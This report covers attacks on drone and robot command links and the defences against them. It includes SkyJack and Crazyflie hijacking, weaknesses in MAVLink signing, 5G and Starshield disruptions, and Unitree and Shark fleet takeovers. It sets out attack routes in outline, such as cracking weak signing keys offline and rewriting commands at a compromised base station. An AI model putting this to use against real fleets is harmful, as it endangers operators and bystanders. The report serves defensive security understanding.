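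A drone that receives commands from both its operator and an attacker may follow whichever came last, so the attacker can try to disconnect the operator first. In December 2013 the security researcher Samy Kamkar published the design of SkyJack, a drone that sought out and took over Parrot AR.Drones, popular quadcopters whose Wi-Fi link had no authentication or encryption. The AR.Drone treated whoever was connected as its owner, and its only protection was that it refused a second pilot while the first was connected. SkyJack exploited a weakness in Wi-Fi to disconnect the owner, then joined as the new pilot, with full control and a view through the camera.

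An attacker who breaks into the ground station doesn't need any of this. Commands from there arrive over the right link with the right credentials, so the drone would probably obey them. Attackers may be able to reach many machines at once through other routes, such as altering commands inside a 5G network or exploiting the Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's robots.

### Displacing the operator of a Crazyflie

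Displacement still worked on a newer drone ten years after SkyJack. *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (Mekdad, Acar and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a Crazyflie 2.1, a tiny quadcopter popular with researchers. The attackers listened for the drone's radio address, jammed the operator's signal with a stronger one, and then connected using the same kind of radio as the operator's, which the drone accepted without any proof of identity.

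When a person was steering the drone, it held its last command and stayed in the air after it lost contact with the operator, and the researchers took complete control. When it was flying autonomously, it crashed.

The autonomous flight ended worse than the manual one. The program flying the drone sent its instructions through the ground station, so the drone lost its pilot in both flights, but in autonomous mode it had no safe behaviour to fall back on. Mekdad and colleagues blame this for the crash. In this report's terms, the manual flight ended in takeover and the autonomous one in denial, although anyone near the crash could have picked up the drone, which would have made it capture.

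The team tested one model in a controlled setting, and a drone that weighs a few dozen grams has little room for security hardware, so the study is better evidence about unauthenticated links than about small drones in general.

### Which products have closed the gap

Among the products that Shelby (2026) compares in *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT*, those from DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, have the most thorough protection for their control link. DJI's OcuSync link is encrypted with new keys each time the drone powers on, so commands recorded on one flight should not work if an attacker replays them after a restart. On recent enterprise models, the drone and controller also check each other's certificates, and each keeps its private key in a protected part of its processor. These measures should stop a stranger's controller from connecting.

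Outsiders can't fully check OcuSync's security because its design is closed. Shelby points to an earlier case in which researchers found that DJI drones broadcast their own position and the operator's without encryption, although the company had said otherwise. Some older DJI models also used an obsolete Wi-Fi encryption scheme.

WPA3, the current Wi-Fi security standard, requires devices to authenticate the messages that tell them to disconnect, which closes the weakness SkyJack used. An attacker can still break the connection by jamming, as in the Crazyflie experiment, but can't take the owner's place without the password.

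Open-source drone software can check that commands come from an authorized sender, but owners have to switch this feature on. PX4 now includes message authentication in every build, and QGroundControl, a widely used ground-station program, also has code for it.

### MAVLink's optional signature

Most open-source drones receive commands through MAVLink, a protocol whose format is public. Version 1 has no authentication or encryption, so, as Shelby says, anyone who can transmit on the right frequency can inject commands. Version 2 lets the sender add a signature that the drone can check. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* leaves it to developers to choose which unsigned messages, if any, each product will still accept.

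Many drones accept any command an outsider sends. Message signing lets a drone reject commands from senders without the right key, but according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, it is off by default, and turning it on has no effect until the owner also installs a key. Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*, say that signing is often disabled in practice. They put the number of vehicles running ArduPilot at over a million, but nobody seems to have measured how many of them use signing.

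In March 2026 the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) recorded PX4's default of accepting unsigned messages as a critical flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026) lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10, set by a US cybersecurity agency's industrial-systems team. Without signing, anyone who can reach the drone's MAVLink interface can send it any message, including one that opens a command line on the autopilot. This could give an attacker lasting control of the software, which is capture rather than just takeover. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), credits Dolev Aviv of the security company Cyviation with reporting the flaw and lists no known exploitation at the time.

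PX4's developers had documented this behaviour, and the fix is a feature that already existed. The score is still fair because someone who buys a finished drone may never learn that the setting exists.

### How the signature works

Descriptions of the signature disagree. Shelby calls it an HMAC, a standard way of combining a key with a message by hashing twice. ArduPilot's *Packet Signing* describes a SHA-512 hash of the key. The specification, MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, describes something simpler:

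$$\text{signature} = \text{first 48 bits of SHA-256}(\text{key} \,\|\, \text{packet} \,\|\, \text{link ID} \,\|\, \text{timestamp})$$

The symbol $\|$ means that one item follows another. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into a 256-bit number that changes unpredictably if even one bit of the input changes. The ground station and the drone share a secret 32-byte key, so the drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the result differs.

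HMAC exists partly because a plain hash of this kind can let an attacker add to the end of a signed message and compute a valid new hash without knowing the key. This attack requires the whole hash, but MAVLink transmits only 48 of its 256 bits, so the lack of HMAC probably matters less than the short signature.

A 48-bit signature has $2^{48}$, or about 281 trillion, possible values. An attacker without the key can only guess, and has to send each guess to the drone to find out whether it works. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying every value takes

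$$\frac{2^{48}}{1{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds} \approx 8{,}900\ \text{years}$$

On average, the attacker would succeed halfway through the search, after about 4,450 years. During a half-hour flight, the chance of guessing a valid signature is about 1 in 156 million. A thousand guesses a second is close to the limit for a typical telemetry radio. Shelby gives a top rate of 250 kilobits per second for these links, and a signed packet takes at least 25 bytes, so the link can carry at most about 1,250 packets a second. A faster network link would allow more guesses, but at a million a second the full search would still take nearly nine years.

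Guessing the key can be much easier than guessing the signature. Someone who records a single signed message can test possible keys against it on their own computer, without sending the drone anything. This is infeasible if the key is 32 random bytes, but MAVLink also allows a key made by hashing a phrase that the user types in, and people choose weak phrases. A good graphics card can test a billion guesses a second, so it could try all of the roughly 209 billion combinations of eight lower-case letters in three and a half minutes.

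The timestamp is meant to stop replay attacks. It counts ten-microsecond units from the start of 2015 and must increase with every message on a link. The drone rejects a message if its timestamp is older than that of the last message it accepted from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the drone's own clock. An attacker can't change the timestamp on a recorded message without invalidating the signature.

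This protection relies on the drone's clock being roughly right. MAVLink recommends saving the time at least once a minute, but PX4 writes it to storage only when the owner sets a key or shuts the drone down properly, and most people pull out the battery instead. After a restart, the saved time may be weeks old. Until the drone gets the correct time from a satellite or a newly signed message, it may be unable to detect an old command.

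PX4 and ArduPilot also make exceptions to signing. PX4 always accepts three kinds of unsigned message: radio status, reports of nearby aircraft and collision warnings. This is sensible because the equipment that sends them may not support signing, but it could let an attacker send false traffic reports. ArduPilot exempts USB connections, and anyone who plugs in a cable can erase the signing key, according to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*.

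### What a valid signature leaves open

Signing makes it very hard for a stranger to forge a command. It doesn't help with the following:

- Jamming: the drone can't check a message that never arrives. An attacker can still cut the link and exploit the lost-link behaviour.
- Eavesdropping: the messages travel unencrypted, so a listener can read the drone's position and perhaps its route. A spoofer needs exactly this information to steer a drone with false satellite signals.
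- Stolen keys: anyone who has the key can produce perfect signatures.
- Harmful commands from an authorised station: a signature identifies the sender, and says nothing about whether the order is safe.

Encrypting the link protects against eavesdropping. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* treats signing as optional if the link already runs over an encrypted radio or a virtual private network, since those can also authenticate the traffic. Protecting against jamming requires the radio defences described in earlier sections. The last item on the list is the hardest to prevent, because securing the link doesn't stop someone who is authorised to use it.

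### When the ground station is the attacker

ArduPilot's *Security* makes users responsible for securing the control link and treats the ground station as trusted. It says a ground station can switch off the motors in mid-air or fly the vehicle into a hillside "as a matter of course". When researchers report that a strange setting makes the simulated drone crash, ArduPilot's developers generally don't count it as a security flaw.

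Operators sometimes need to give drastic commands, and an autopilot that overrode them could cause accidents. That is a reason for the autopilot to obey, but only if nobody has broken into the pilot's laptop.

Konapalli and colleagues studied what an attacker could do to ArduPilot using only legitimate inputs. They traced how a command passes through the software's chain of controllers, from position to speed to tilt to motor power, and looked for places where a valid input could mislead the software. An attacker could upload a new mission, or change the home point so that the drone later returns to a different place.

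Changing a drone's settings may be more dangerous than sending it direct orders because the effects are harder to spot. The autopilot has hundreds of adjustable limits, gains and thresholds, including the threshold at which the filter rejects a satellite fix. An attacker who raised that threshold would make a later spoofing attack much easier, and the drone would fly normally in the meantime.

Konapalli and colleagues also question how ArduPilot recognises an emergency. The software declares a crash only if eight conditions all hold for at least two seconds, among them a lean of at least 15° and a horizontal speed below 10 metres per second. They contrast this with the traditional approach to safety, which assumes a fault unless certain conditions show otherwise. They suspect that some real crashes wouldn't meet all eight conditions, but they didn't produce such a crash.

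That is typical of the paper, which maps what an attacker could try and leaves most of the testing to future work. Its conclusion says the researchers "demonstrated" that legitimate inputs can destabilise flight, which is a stronger claim than the analysis supports. The general point is still sound, since ArduPilot's own developers say a ground station can crash the vehicle.

Makers can reduce the risk by locking settings that nobody should need to change in the field, which ArduPilot supports. Locking doesn't work for commands that are sometimes useful but disastrous at the wrong moment.

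### Checking each command before it takes effect

Releasing a parachute is a good example of such a command. According to ArduPilot's documentation, the drone should do this only under certain conditions, including that the motors are running, the drone isn't climbing and it is above a minimum height. Earlier researchers found that the software didn't enforce all of these conditions, so an attacker could open the parachute during a climb.

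*Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) presents DATUM, which uses a program on the drone to check each message against a set of rules before it reaches the autopilot. The rules specify who may send what, in which order, with which values and under which conditions. The program blocks any message that breaks them.

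The order of messages sent to a drone can matter as much as their content. To load a mission, a ground station announces how many items it will send, then sends them one by one. In one reported incident, the autopilot software ArduPilot accepted fewer items than the station had announced, and items from an earlier failed upload stayed in memory. Partway through the flight, the drone began following the old plan. Although no single message was wrong, a rule requiring the number of items to match the announcement would have stopped the upload.

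Rules can also cover settings that are safe alone but dangerous together. In PX4, a high limit on how fast the drone may pitch (tip its nose up or down) is safe with some control gains but can make the drone unstable with others. DATUM can accept or reject a new limit based on the current gains.

The checks take little time. In simulation, they raised the average delay per message from 30 to 57 microseconds in ArduPilot and from 21 to 58 in PX4. Amorim and colleagues put the normal delay between a ground station and a drone at 2 to 5 milliseconds, so a pilot wouldn't notice the difference.

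Writing the rules correctly is harder. MAVLink has more than 200 kinds of message, and someone has to decide what is safe for each. A small mistake can also reverse a safety rule. As printed in the paper, the parachute rule has the height comparison backwards and would allow release only at or below the minimum height, though the error is probably in the text rather than the software.

The approach also works better against sabotage than against theft. An attacker at a compromised ground station could have the drone fly to a field where a van is waiting and land softly. The mission would have the right number of items, and every value would be within its limits. Only a rule about where the drone may go would stop the theft, and the ground station must not be able to change that rule.

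### Keeping a break-in contained

DATUM assumes that every message passes through its checkpoint. An attacker who has taken over the drone's networking software might be able to bypass the checkpoint. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dealt with this part of the problem in an earlier programme, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS).

*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes how HACMS worked. Researchers first showed that an attacker could hijack an undefended drone through its network drivers. They then rebuilt the software on seL4, a very small operating-system core with a mathematical proof that it keeps programs apart. Each program runs in its own compartment and can reach another only through channels the designer set up, so an attacker who breaks into the networking compartment is stuck there. HACMS also produced SMACCMPilot,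 an autopilot that accepts only authenticated and correctly formed commands, though few people have adopted it.

HACMS keeps a break-in from spreading, but it lets through a harmful command that is correctly formed and comes from an authorised station. DATUM has the opposite weakness, so Amorim and colleagues combined the two. Their design puts the networking software in one compartment and the autopilot in another, with DATUM's checks on the only path between them. It should withstand an attacker who controls both the ground station and the drone's networking software, but not one who has compromised the autopilot.

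They ran ArduPilot and PX4 on a simulated computer in three setups:

| Setup | ArduPilot: delay | ArduPilot: memory | PX4: delay | PX4: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | 3.4 ms | 39 MB | 1.0 ms | 90 MB |
| With isolation | 3.8 ms | 71 MB | 6.7 ms | 121 MB |
| With isolation and command checks | 4.1 ms | 85 MB | 6.9 ms | 135 MB |

Isolation causes most of the delay. The researchers say the drone could still be controlled reliably, and think a better way of passing data between compartments would reduce the delay. They did not fly a physical drone with the system.

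The checks caught all three attacks in the test: the parachute, the unsafe settings and the mismatched mission. But the researchers had written rules for those three attacks, so the test doesn't show how many other attacks the rules would catch. The rules can also forbid useful commands. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a skilled pilot who opens the parachute against the rules to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash.

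### AI as a flaw finder

Rules can only cover known dangers, and AI is now good at finding new ones. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that looks for logic mistakes in PX4 and ArduPilot. These mistakes are hard to find by ordinary testing because they make the software do the wrong thing without crashing.

One agent reads the code that a command passes through and proposes a flaw. Another writes a test and runs it in a simulator. A third reads the flight log to see whether the predicted misbehaviour happened. The numbers fell at each step:

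- The first agent proposed 428 possible flaws.
- The system set aside 235 that it couldn't test without particular hardware, such as a camera mount or a winch.
- Of the other 193, it rejected 46 after testing and reported 147.
- Two human experts rejected 40 of those and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 105 confirmed flaws.

More than half of the flaws (57) came from poor handling of a command's values. In another 29, parts of the software had inconsistent information about the drone's state. For example, an operator tells a PX4 drone to pause, perhaps because there is an obstacle ahead. The display changes to "hold", but a timing error keeps the drone flying towards its next waypoint.

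Eight flaws were failures of safeguards. For example, PX4 checks a mission against the no-fly zones when the operator uploads it, but doesn't reliably check again if the operator adds a zone later. The drone can accept the new zone and then fly into it, so a no-fly zone may not limit what a hijacker could do.

In a small trial, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found a known flaw in all three attempts when researchers gave it only the relevant code, but missed it every time when given the complete source files. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-5.4 and would probably need less help narrowing down the code.

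The search covered what happens after a drone accepts a command, not how an outsider could get one accepted. Most of the 105 flaws are therefore of little use to someone who can't already send the drone commands it will accept. They matter most on unsigned links and at compromised ground stations, where they give an attacker more ways to cause harm without sending anything that looks suspicious. Liang and colleagues have published the list, so attackers can read it, and defenders can use it to fix the code or write a rule for each flaw.

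These results give some support to Withington's view that AI could shorten the otherwise extremely difficult work of breaking into a proprietary link. An AI system that can trace a command through an unfamiliar autopilot is doing part of that work. But PX4 and ArduPilot are open source, whereas an attacker facing a military drone would first have to obtain its code. If the link uses sound cryptography, understanding the software doesn't reveal the key. AI would help most where the designers had relied on keeping the design secret or had made a mistake.

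### Keys on machines that get lost

A drone carries its signing key over land its operator doesn't control, so someone who recovers a lost drone may also get the key. PX4 stores the key on a removable memory card, and its developers warn that anyone holding the card can read it.

MAVLink uses the same key to make a signature and to check one, so anyone who takes the key from a crashed drone can sign commands to every other drone that uses it. Sharing one key across a fleet is convenient because any ground station can then fly any drone. But if 100 drones share a key and each has a 1% chance of being lost on a flight, there is a 63% chance of losing at least one copy of the key when they all fly once.

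Radio encryption can have the same problem. According to Shelby, the firmware on many hobby telemetry radios supports encryption, but all the radios in a network share a single fixed key. Losing one radio therefore exposes the others in its network.

The simplest improvement is to give each drone its own key, so that a key taken from a stolen drone can command only that drone. Public-key cryptography is stronger because the ground station signs commands with a private key that never leaves it, and the drone carries only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. DJI's protected storage makes a key harder to extract from the hardware.

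ArduPilot sends a new key to the vehicle unencrypted, so the owner should install it over a cable or another secure connection. Two versions of PX4's documentation give different rules for installing keys. In one, the drone accepts a new key only over USB. In the other, it accepts one over any link while disarmed, but once it has a key, any change needs a message signed with the current one. Under the second rule, an outsider who sent a disarmed drone its first key could lock the owner out.

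Armies have to plan for the capture of ground stations too. Encrypted military radios don't stop an enemy from using a captured station, because its radio will also encrypt the enemy's commands. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a system designed on the assumption that an enemy may capture any machine in the field and extract its keys. Only the commander and the offline authority that issues certificates are treated as safe.

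Each machine has a certificate that proves its identity, but it also needs a credential signed by the commander before it is allowed to do anything. The credential names one sender and one receiver, lists the permitted operations and has an expiry time. A station might have permission to watch a drone's video but not to steer the drone. To hand a drone to another station, the commander changes or cancels the credentials. If the enemy captures a station, the commander adds its credential to a list of cancelled ones and sends the list to all the other machines.

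The prototype added this to unmodified MAVLink software by passing the traffic through a small extra program at each end. It worked over Wi-Fi and over tactical military radios, where delays were roughly a hundred times longer. Rebolo and colleagues recommend the military radios for links between commanders and ground stations, and faster radios for flying the drones.

Cancelling a station's credential only works once the drone receives the cancellation, and Rebolo and colleagues expect an enemy to delay it. A drone under jamming may not receive notice that a station has been captured, and would keep accepting its commands until the credential expires. Credentials that expire sooner reduce that risk, but a drone that stays out longer than planned may then reject its own operator's commands. For a two-hour flight, a three-hour credential is probably a reasonable compromise, while a month-long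 one would give whoever captured the station plenty of time to send commands.

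## Can a whole fleet be taken through its network, its maker's cloud or its Bluetooth?

An attacker who steals a key or captures a ground station usually gains control of one team's machines. Thousands of drones or robots may depend on the same mobile network, satellite service or manufacturer's server, so an attacker who controls that shared system could affect many more. Researchers have demonstrated most of the steps in such an attack, but usually on one or two machines. The clearest case of a real fleet losing its links came in autumn 2026, when the satellite service that Ukraine's drones relied on began to cut them off above a certain speed.

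### The parties in between

A pilot who can see the drone needs only a radio to control it. An operator flying a delivery drone 50 km away may send commands through a phone company's base stations and central computers. The owner of a household robot often sends commands from a phone app through the maker's cloud service.

Each of these parties can cause harm if an attacker has broken into its systems, if it is itself hostile, or if it refuses to provide the service. The amount of harm depends mostly on the party's role.

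A mobile or satellite operator only carries messages, but it can delay or drop them and see which machines are communicating. It can also change a command, unless the drone checks each message with a key that the carrier doesn't have. That check prevents the carrier from taking over the drone, though it can still block the link.

The maker has far more power because it writes the software and can usually replace it with an update. Checks in the current software give little protection against the maker, since the next update could remove them. A cloud service that issues keys or commands is nearly as powerful.

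### Flying over 5G

Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (*When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, 2026) tested what an attacker could do from three positions in a 5G network that carries a drone's control link. They built the network in software, with simulated radio and small programs in place of the drone and the ground station. They also ran the first of their attacks on a commercial Nokia core, the central system that manages subscribers and routes their traffic.

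In the first position, the attacker is just another customer. A 5G operator can divide its network into "slices", which are virtual networks for different users, and the attacker has a device in the same slice as the drone. On the Nokia core's default settings, devices in the same slice could reach one another directly. The researchers sent the drone unwanted traffic, either directly or by bouncing it off another device, and counted the commands that never arrived:

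| Network | Route of the unwanted traffic | Commands sent | Commands lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia core | Direct | 210 | 12 (5.7%) |
| Nokia core | Bounced | 209 | 34 (16.3%) |
| Simulated | Direct | 126 | 20 (15.9%) |
| Simulated | Bounced | 126 | 25 (19.8%) |

An ordinary connection test would have shown little wrong. On the Nokia core, 2 to 3% of test messages were lost, and the typical round trip during the direct attack took 25 milliseconds. But one in a hundred round trips took more than 600 milliseconds, long enough for a drone flying at 20 metres per second to travel 12 metres.

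Sending each command several times would help. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance of three attempts all failing would be less than 1%. But the losses probably come in bursts, so repeats sent close together may all be lost.

The simulated network lost only 0.1% of test messages but 16 to 20% of commands, so many commands may have reached the drone's program and got lost there among the unwanted traffic. A real autopilot might handle that traffic better or worse, so the simulated figures may not match a real drone's.

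Moving the attacker's device to a different slice and data network stopped the direct attack, and a filter stopped the bounced one. Neither fix added measurable delay. The researchers tested both only on the simulated network, and they note that separate slices alone don't guarantee capacity for the drone.

The second attacker is an insider who can reach the core's control functions. The team found flaws in Open5GS, the open-source core they used, that let this attacker crash two of these functions: the directory through which the core's parts find one another, and the manager of data sessions. When the drone moved from one base station to the next, a healthy core would have restored the connection after a short gap. The damaged core couldn't, so the drone went into its failsafe and aborted the mission. The directory was down for up to 395 seconds.

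That is denial of service, and it could affect a whole fleet because every drone that changed base stations during the outage would need the same core. Open5GS's maintainer has fixed the flaws. Limiting which programs could contact the control functions, and requiring those programs to prove their identity with certificates, reduced what an insider could do without adding noticeable delay. Encrypting the traffic between them did not help because the harmful requests came from inside.

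In the third position, the attacker controls a base station that the network still trusts. 5G's radio encryption ends at the base station, so the commands are readable there. The researchers rewrote navigation commands at that point to send the simulated drone where they chose. The link stayed up, and the ground station's session looked normal.

Of the three attacks, only this one took over the drone. Encrypting the connection from the base station to the core did not prevent it, because the attacker changed the commands before that encryption began. MAVLink signing stopped the attack, and commands still took about 19 to 20 milliseconds to arrive. However, when the researchers set the ground station's clock back to 2020, the drone rejected the station's genuine commands, so an operator with a badly wrong clock could lose control even without an attack.

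Sonaglio and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the base station, and they don't suggest that this is easy. They also used no real autopilot. But the result follows from where the encryption ends, so it should apply to any 5G network that carries unsigned commands. The mobile industry's rules for drones don't prevent these attacks, because they govern which drone and controller may connect, and all three attacks begin after the two have connected.

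### Satellite internet as a switch

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, can connect a drone to its operator far beyond the range of a ground transmitter. But SpaceX can decide which terminals work. In February 2026 it blocked unauthorised terminals that Russian forces were using, so Russia turned to mesh radios.

The block also affected how Ukraine used the service. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) quotes Kirill Lyukov, who heads the drone department at a Ukrainian charity that supports the army. Lyukov said further restrictions followed the block and made terminals disconnect above about 70 km/h. That makes an ordinary terminal much less useful on a drone. Ukraine's armed forces avoided the limit by using special accounts on Starshield, the military version of the service.

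Ukraine's faster drones therefore depended on an exemption, which stopped working properly on the night of 14 October 2026. Units reported losing contact with their drones at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h. The next day, the threshold for losing contact rose to 160 km/h. According to *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026), this first cap lasted ten days and returned by 12 November, after nearly three weeks at full speed.

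The cap mattered most for interceptors, the drones that Ukraine flies into incoming Russian ones. Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that some of Ukraine's most-used drones could fly at only half their previous speed. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that interceptors lost contact with their operators above the limit and couldn't match Russia's jet-powered drones. At 160 km/h, an interceptor takes seven and a half minutes to cover 20 km, twice as long as at 320 km/h.

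The measured effect in October was fairly small. The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026) cites Institute for the Study of War figures showing that the share of Russian jet drones Ukraine intercepted fell from 77% to about 74%. For every 100 launched, about 26 got through instead of 23, an increase of 13%. Cook reports that Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 jet drones in November. At that rate, a drop of three percentage points would let nearly 200 more through in a month.

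Comparing interception rates before and after the cap can't isolate its effect. Ukraine's interception was improving at the time, and some units reported rates of around 80%, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026). The rate might have risen without the cap, so the drop may understate the harm.

By late November the main complaint came from crews flying strike drones. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) cites two Ukrainian military sources who said the cap had led to heavy drone losses and cancelled missions. Halving a drone's speed doubles the time it spends within reach of air defences.

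One of these sources said that the cap applied only over Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. That is hard to reconcile with Zelensky's statement earlier in the month that the cap was helping Russian drones reach electrical substations, since Ukraine would be defending most of those over territory it held. The restricted area may have shrunk in between, or one of the accounts may be incomplete.

It is also unclear who gave the order. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters it came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). Musk said the US government owns and controls Starshield and decides any limits. A senior US official replied that the president had never made such a request, which leaves open whether someone else there did. In October Lyukov hadn't ruled out a software fault, and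 in November SpaceX told Ukraine there was a technical issue and no restrictions.

The officials' account is a more convincing explanation than a fault, particularly now that the cap has returned at almost the same speed. But users can't easily tell a restriction from a fault. A jammer emits a signal that the victim can look for, whereas a provider can restrict a service by account, speed and place without transmitting anything unusual, so the victim sees only a dropped connection.

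Paying for the service didn't give anyone control over it either. Militarnyi reports that Germany is funding Ukraine's Starshield contract until April 2027. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine’s Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors* that the Ukrainian interceptor maker Wild Hornets began to rethink its plans for air-launched interceptors after the October cap, and that its spokesman pointed to interest in the European satellite operator Eutelsat. A second provider could also restrict its service, but two providers under different governments are less likely to do so on the same night.

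### Robots that can infect one another

A satellite company can cut off a fleet's connection but can't easily take control of the fleet. Weaknesses in the robots' own software can let an attacker do so, and the best-documented examples come from Unitree, a Chinese company that makes relatively affordable walking robots.

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a way to take complete control of four Unitree models: the four-legged Go2 and B2, and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the attack went through the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. It combined three weaknesses:

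- Shared keys: the robots all used the same built-in encryption keys, which Makris had already made public.
- A poor identity check: anyone with those keys could pass as an authorised user.
- Unchecked input: an attacker could put program code where the robot expected Wi-Fi details, and the robot would run it with full privileges.

Each robot has its own Bluetooth radio, so an infected one could search for others nearby and attack them in the same way. If every infected robot infected one more every five minutes, a single robot could lead to more than 100 infections in 35 minutes. Bluetooth has a short range, so this would require a crowded warehouse or showroom. Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only rebooted a robot, so the spread was a prediction at that stage.

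An infection could also be hard to remove. Makris said that an attacker could hide code in the robot's start-up routine and block updates to its firmware (built-in software) without the owner knowing. The robot would then stay captured, because the owner couldn't install an update to fix it.

Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they published, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Makris, who had earlier found a backdoor in another Unitree robot, wondered whether such flaws were deliberate or caused by sloppy development. It is very hard to tell from outside, and an attacker could use either kind.

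In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two ways to take full control of the computer that runs the movement of the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. The one that started over Bluetooth also relied on Unitree's cloud. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that an attacker needed the target robot's key, which the cloud service would give to anyone with a valid Unitree account because it didn't check who owned the robot. With the key, the attacker could reach the Wi-Fi setup program and exploit a memory error there.

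Laflamme tested whether the attack could spread from robot to robot, but only with two G1s in one room. That is enough to show that one robot can infect another, but it gives little evidence of how far an infection would spread among robots that run different software versions or are often switched off or out of range.

Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published, which stopped the attack as tested. Someone who had collected a robot's key earlier could still try to use it, so the robots also needed new firmware. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that firmware released on 1 September should block the attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked this. Laflamme praised the response of Unitree's security team, unlike the researchers who dealt with the company a year earlier.

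The fixes haven't ended the problem. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another critical flaw, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, in some versions of the Go2's software. No attacks using it were known when the record appeared in October.

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners in 2025 to put their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth, but also said, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which few owners will be able to do.

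### When every machine has its own key

Giving each robot its own key, the obvious response to the 2025 flaw, limits the damage from a stolen key only if the server also limits what each key can do.

According to Modern Robotics, each Shark robot vacuum had its own digital certificate for connecting to the cloud, but the certificates' permissions were far too broad. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other. On some models, an attacker could also have seen the live camera picture, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

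The same certificate let its holder send commands to other Shark vacuums in its cloud region. In 24 hours tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those vacuums gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature, which is a rough guide to how many were exposed. tokay0 controlled only one, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw. The maker, SharkNinja, fixed it on its servers in July 2026, so owners didn't have to do anything.

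The flaw was a mistake in permissions, so better encryption wouldn't have prevented it. The server correctly identified the vacuum sending the command but didn't check whether that vacuum was allowed to command another.

### Why shared flaws are different

Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, and each has a 1% chance of being successfully attacked in a given year. If the attacks are independent, the company should expect to lose about 10 robots a year and would almost never lose more than 25. Now suppose the robots all run the same software, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw that gives access to all of them. The average loss is still 10 robots a year, but the company would lose all 1,000 in one year out of 100, on average, and none in the other years.

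A company can keep ten spare robots, but not a thousand. Its own experience also gives little warning, because a fleet with a shared flaw can have a perfect record until someone exploits the flaw.

Shared systems do make repairs easier. SharkNinja and Unitree each fixed a flaw for every customer at once by changing a server. Robots that need new firmware take longer to fix, and some never get it. On 2 December 2026 a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON launched a public database of such flaws. Modern Robotics reports that only 127 of its 255 robot-specific records (49.8%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. An attacker could exploit 167 of the 255 over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything.

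These figures cover only the flaws that people have found and published, so they don't fairly represent all robots. Mayoral-Vilches says researchers concentrate on Unitree largely because its robots are available and affordable. More expensive robots may be no safer. Spain's national cybersecurity agency has described three serious flaws in the controller app for the Vision 60, a four-legged robot used by armed forces. One flaw lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer it without logging in, and the agency knew of no fix.

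The channel that delivers updates needs the most protection. A robot should install an update only if it carries the maker's digital signature, but this makes the maker's signing key the most dangerous shared key. Releasing an update to a few robots first would expose malicious code that acts immediately, but not code set to act later. A stop button that directly cuts power to the motors still works when an attacker controls all the software, provided someone is close enough to press it.

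### Remote staff and driverless cars

Driverless-car companies can also influence a fleet from one central place, the room where remote staff help cars that get stuck. How much an intruder could do there depends on what the staff can command.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, describes its remote staff as advisers. The car's software can send them a question, such as whether a road is closed, and they can answer or suggest a path. The software stays in control of the car and can reject the suggestion. Staff at Vay, a German company, by contrast, drive rental cars to customers from a remote desk, using live video and a steering wheel.

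An intruder with a remote driver's controls could steer and accelerate the car, which is a full takeover. Remote driving also depends heavily on link quality. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 600 milliseconds, like the worst ones in the 5G experiment, the car travels more than 8 metres before a command to brake reaches it. The car therefore needs to be able to stop safely by itself both when the link is slow and when it fails.

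An intruder who could only give advice would have much less power, as long as the car checks the advice against its own sensors and refuses to drive into a wall or a pedestrian. But false advice could still send it down the wrong street or keep it waiting, and its sensors may not help it check the answers to the questions it had to ask. For example, a car that can't tell whether a police officer is waving it through would be unable to recognize a false answer.

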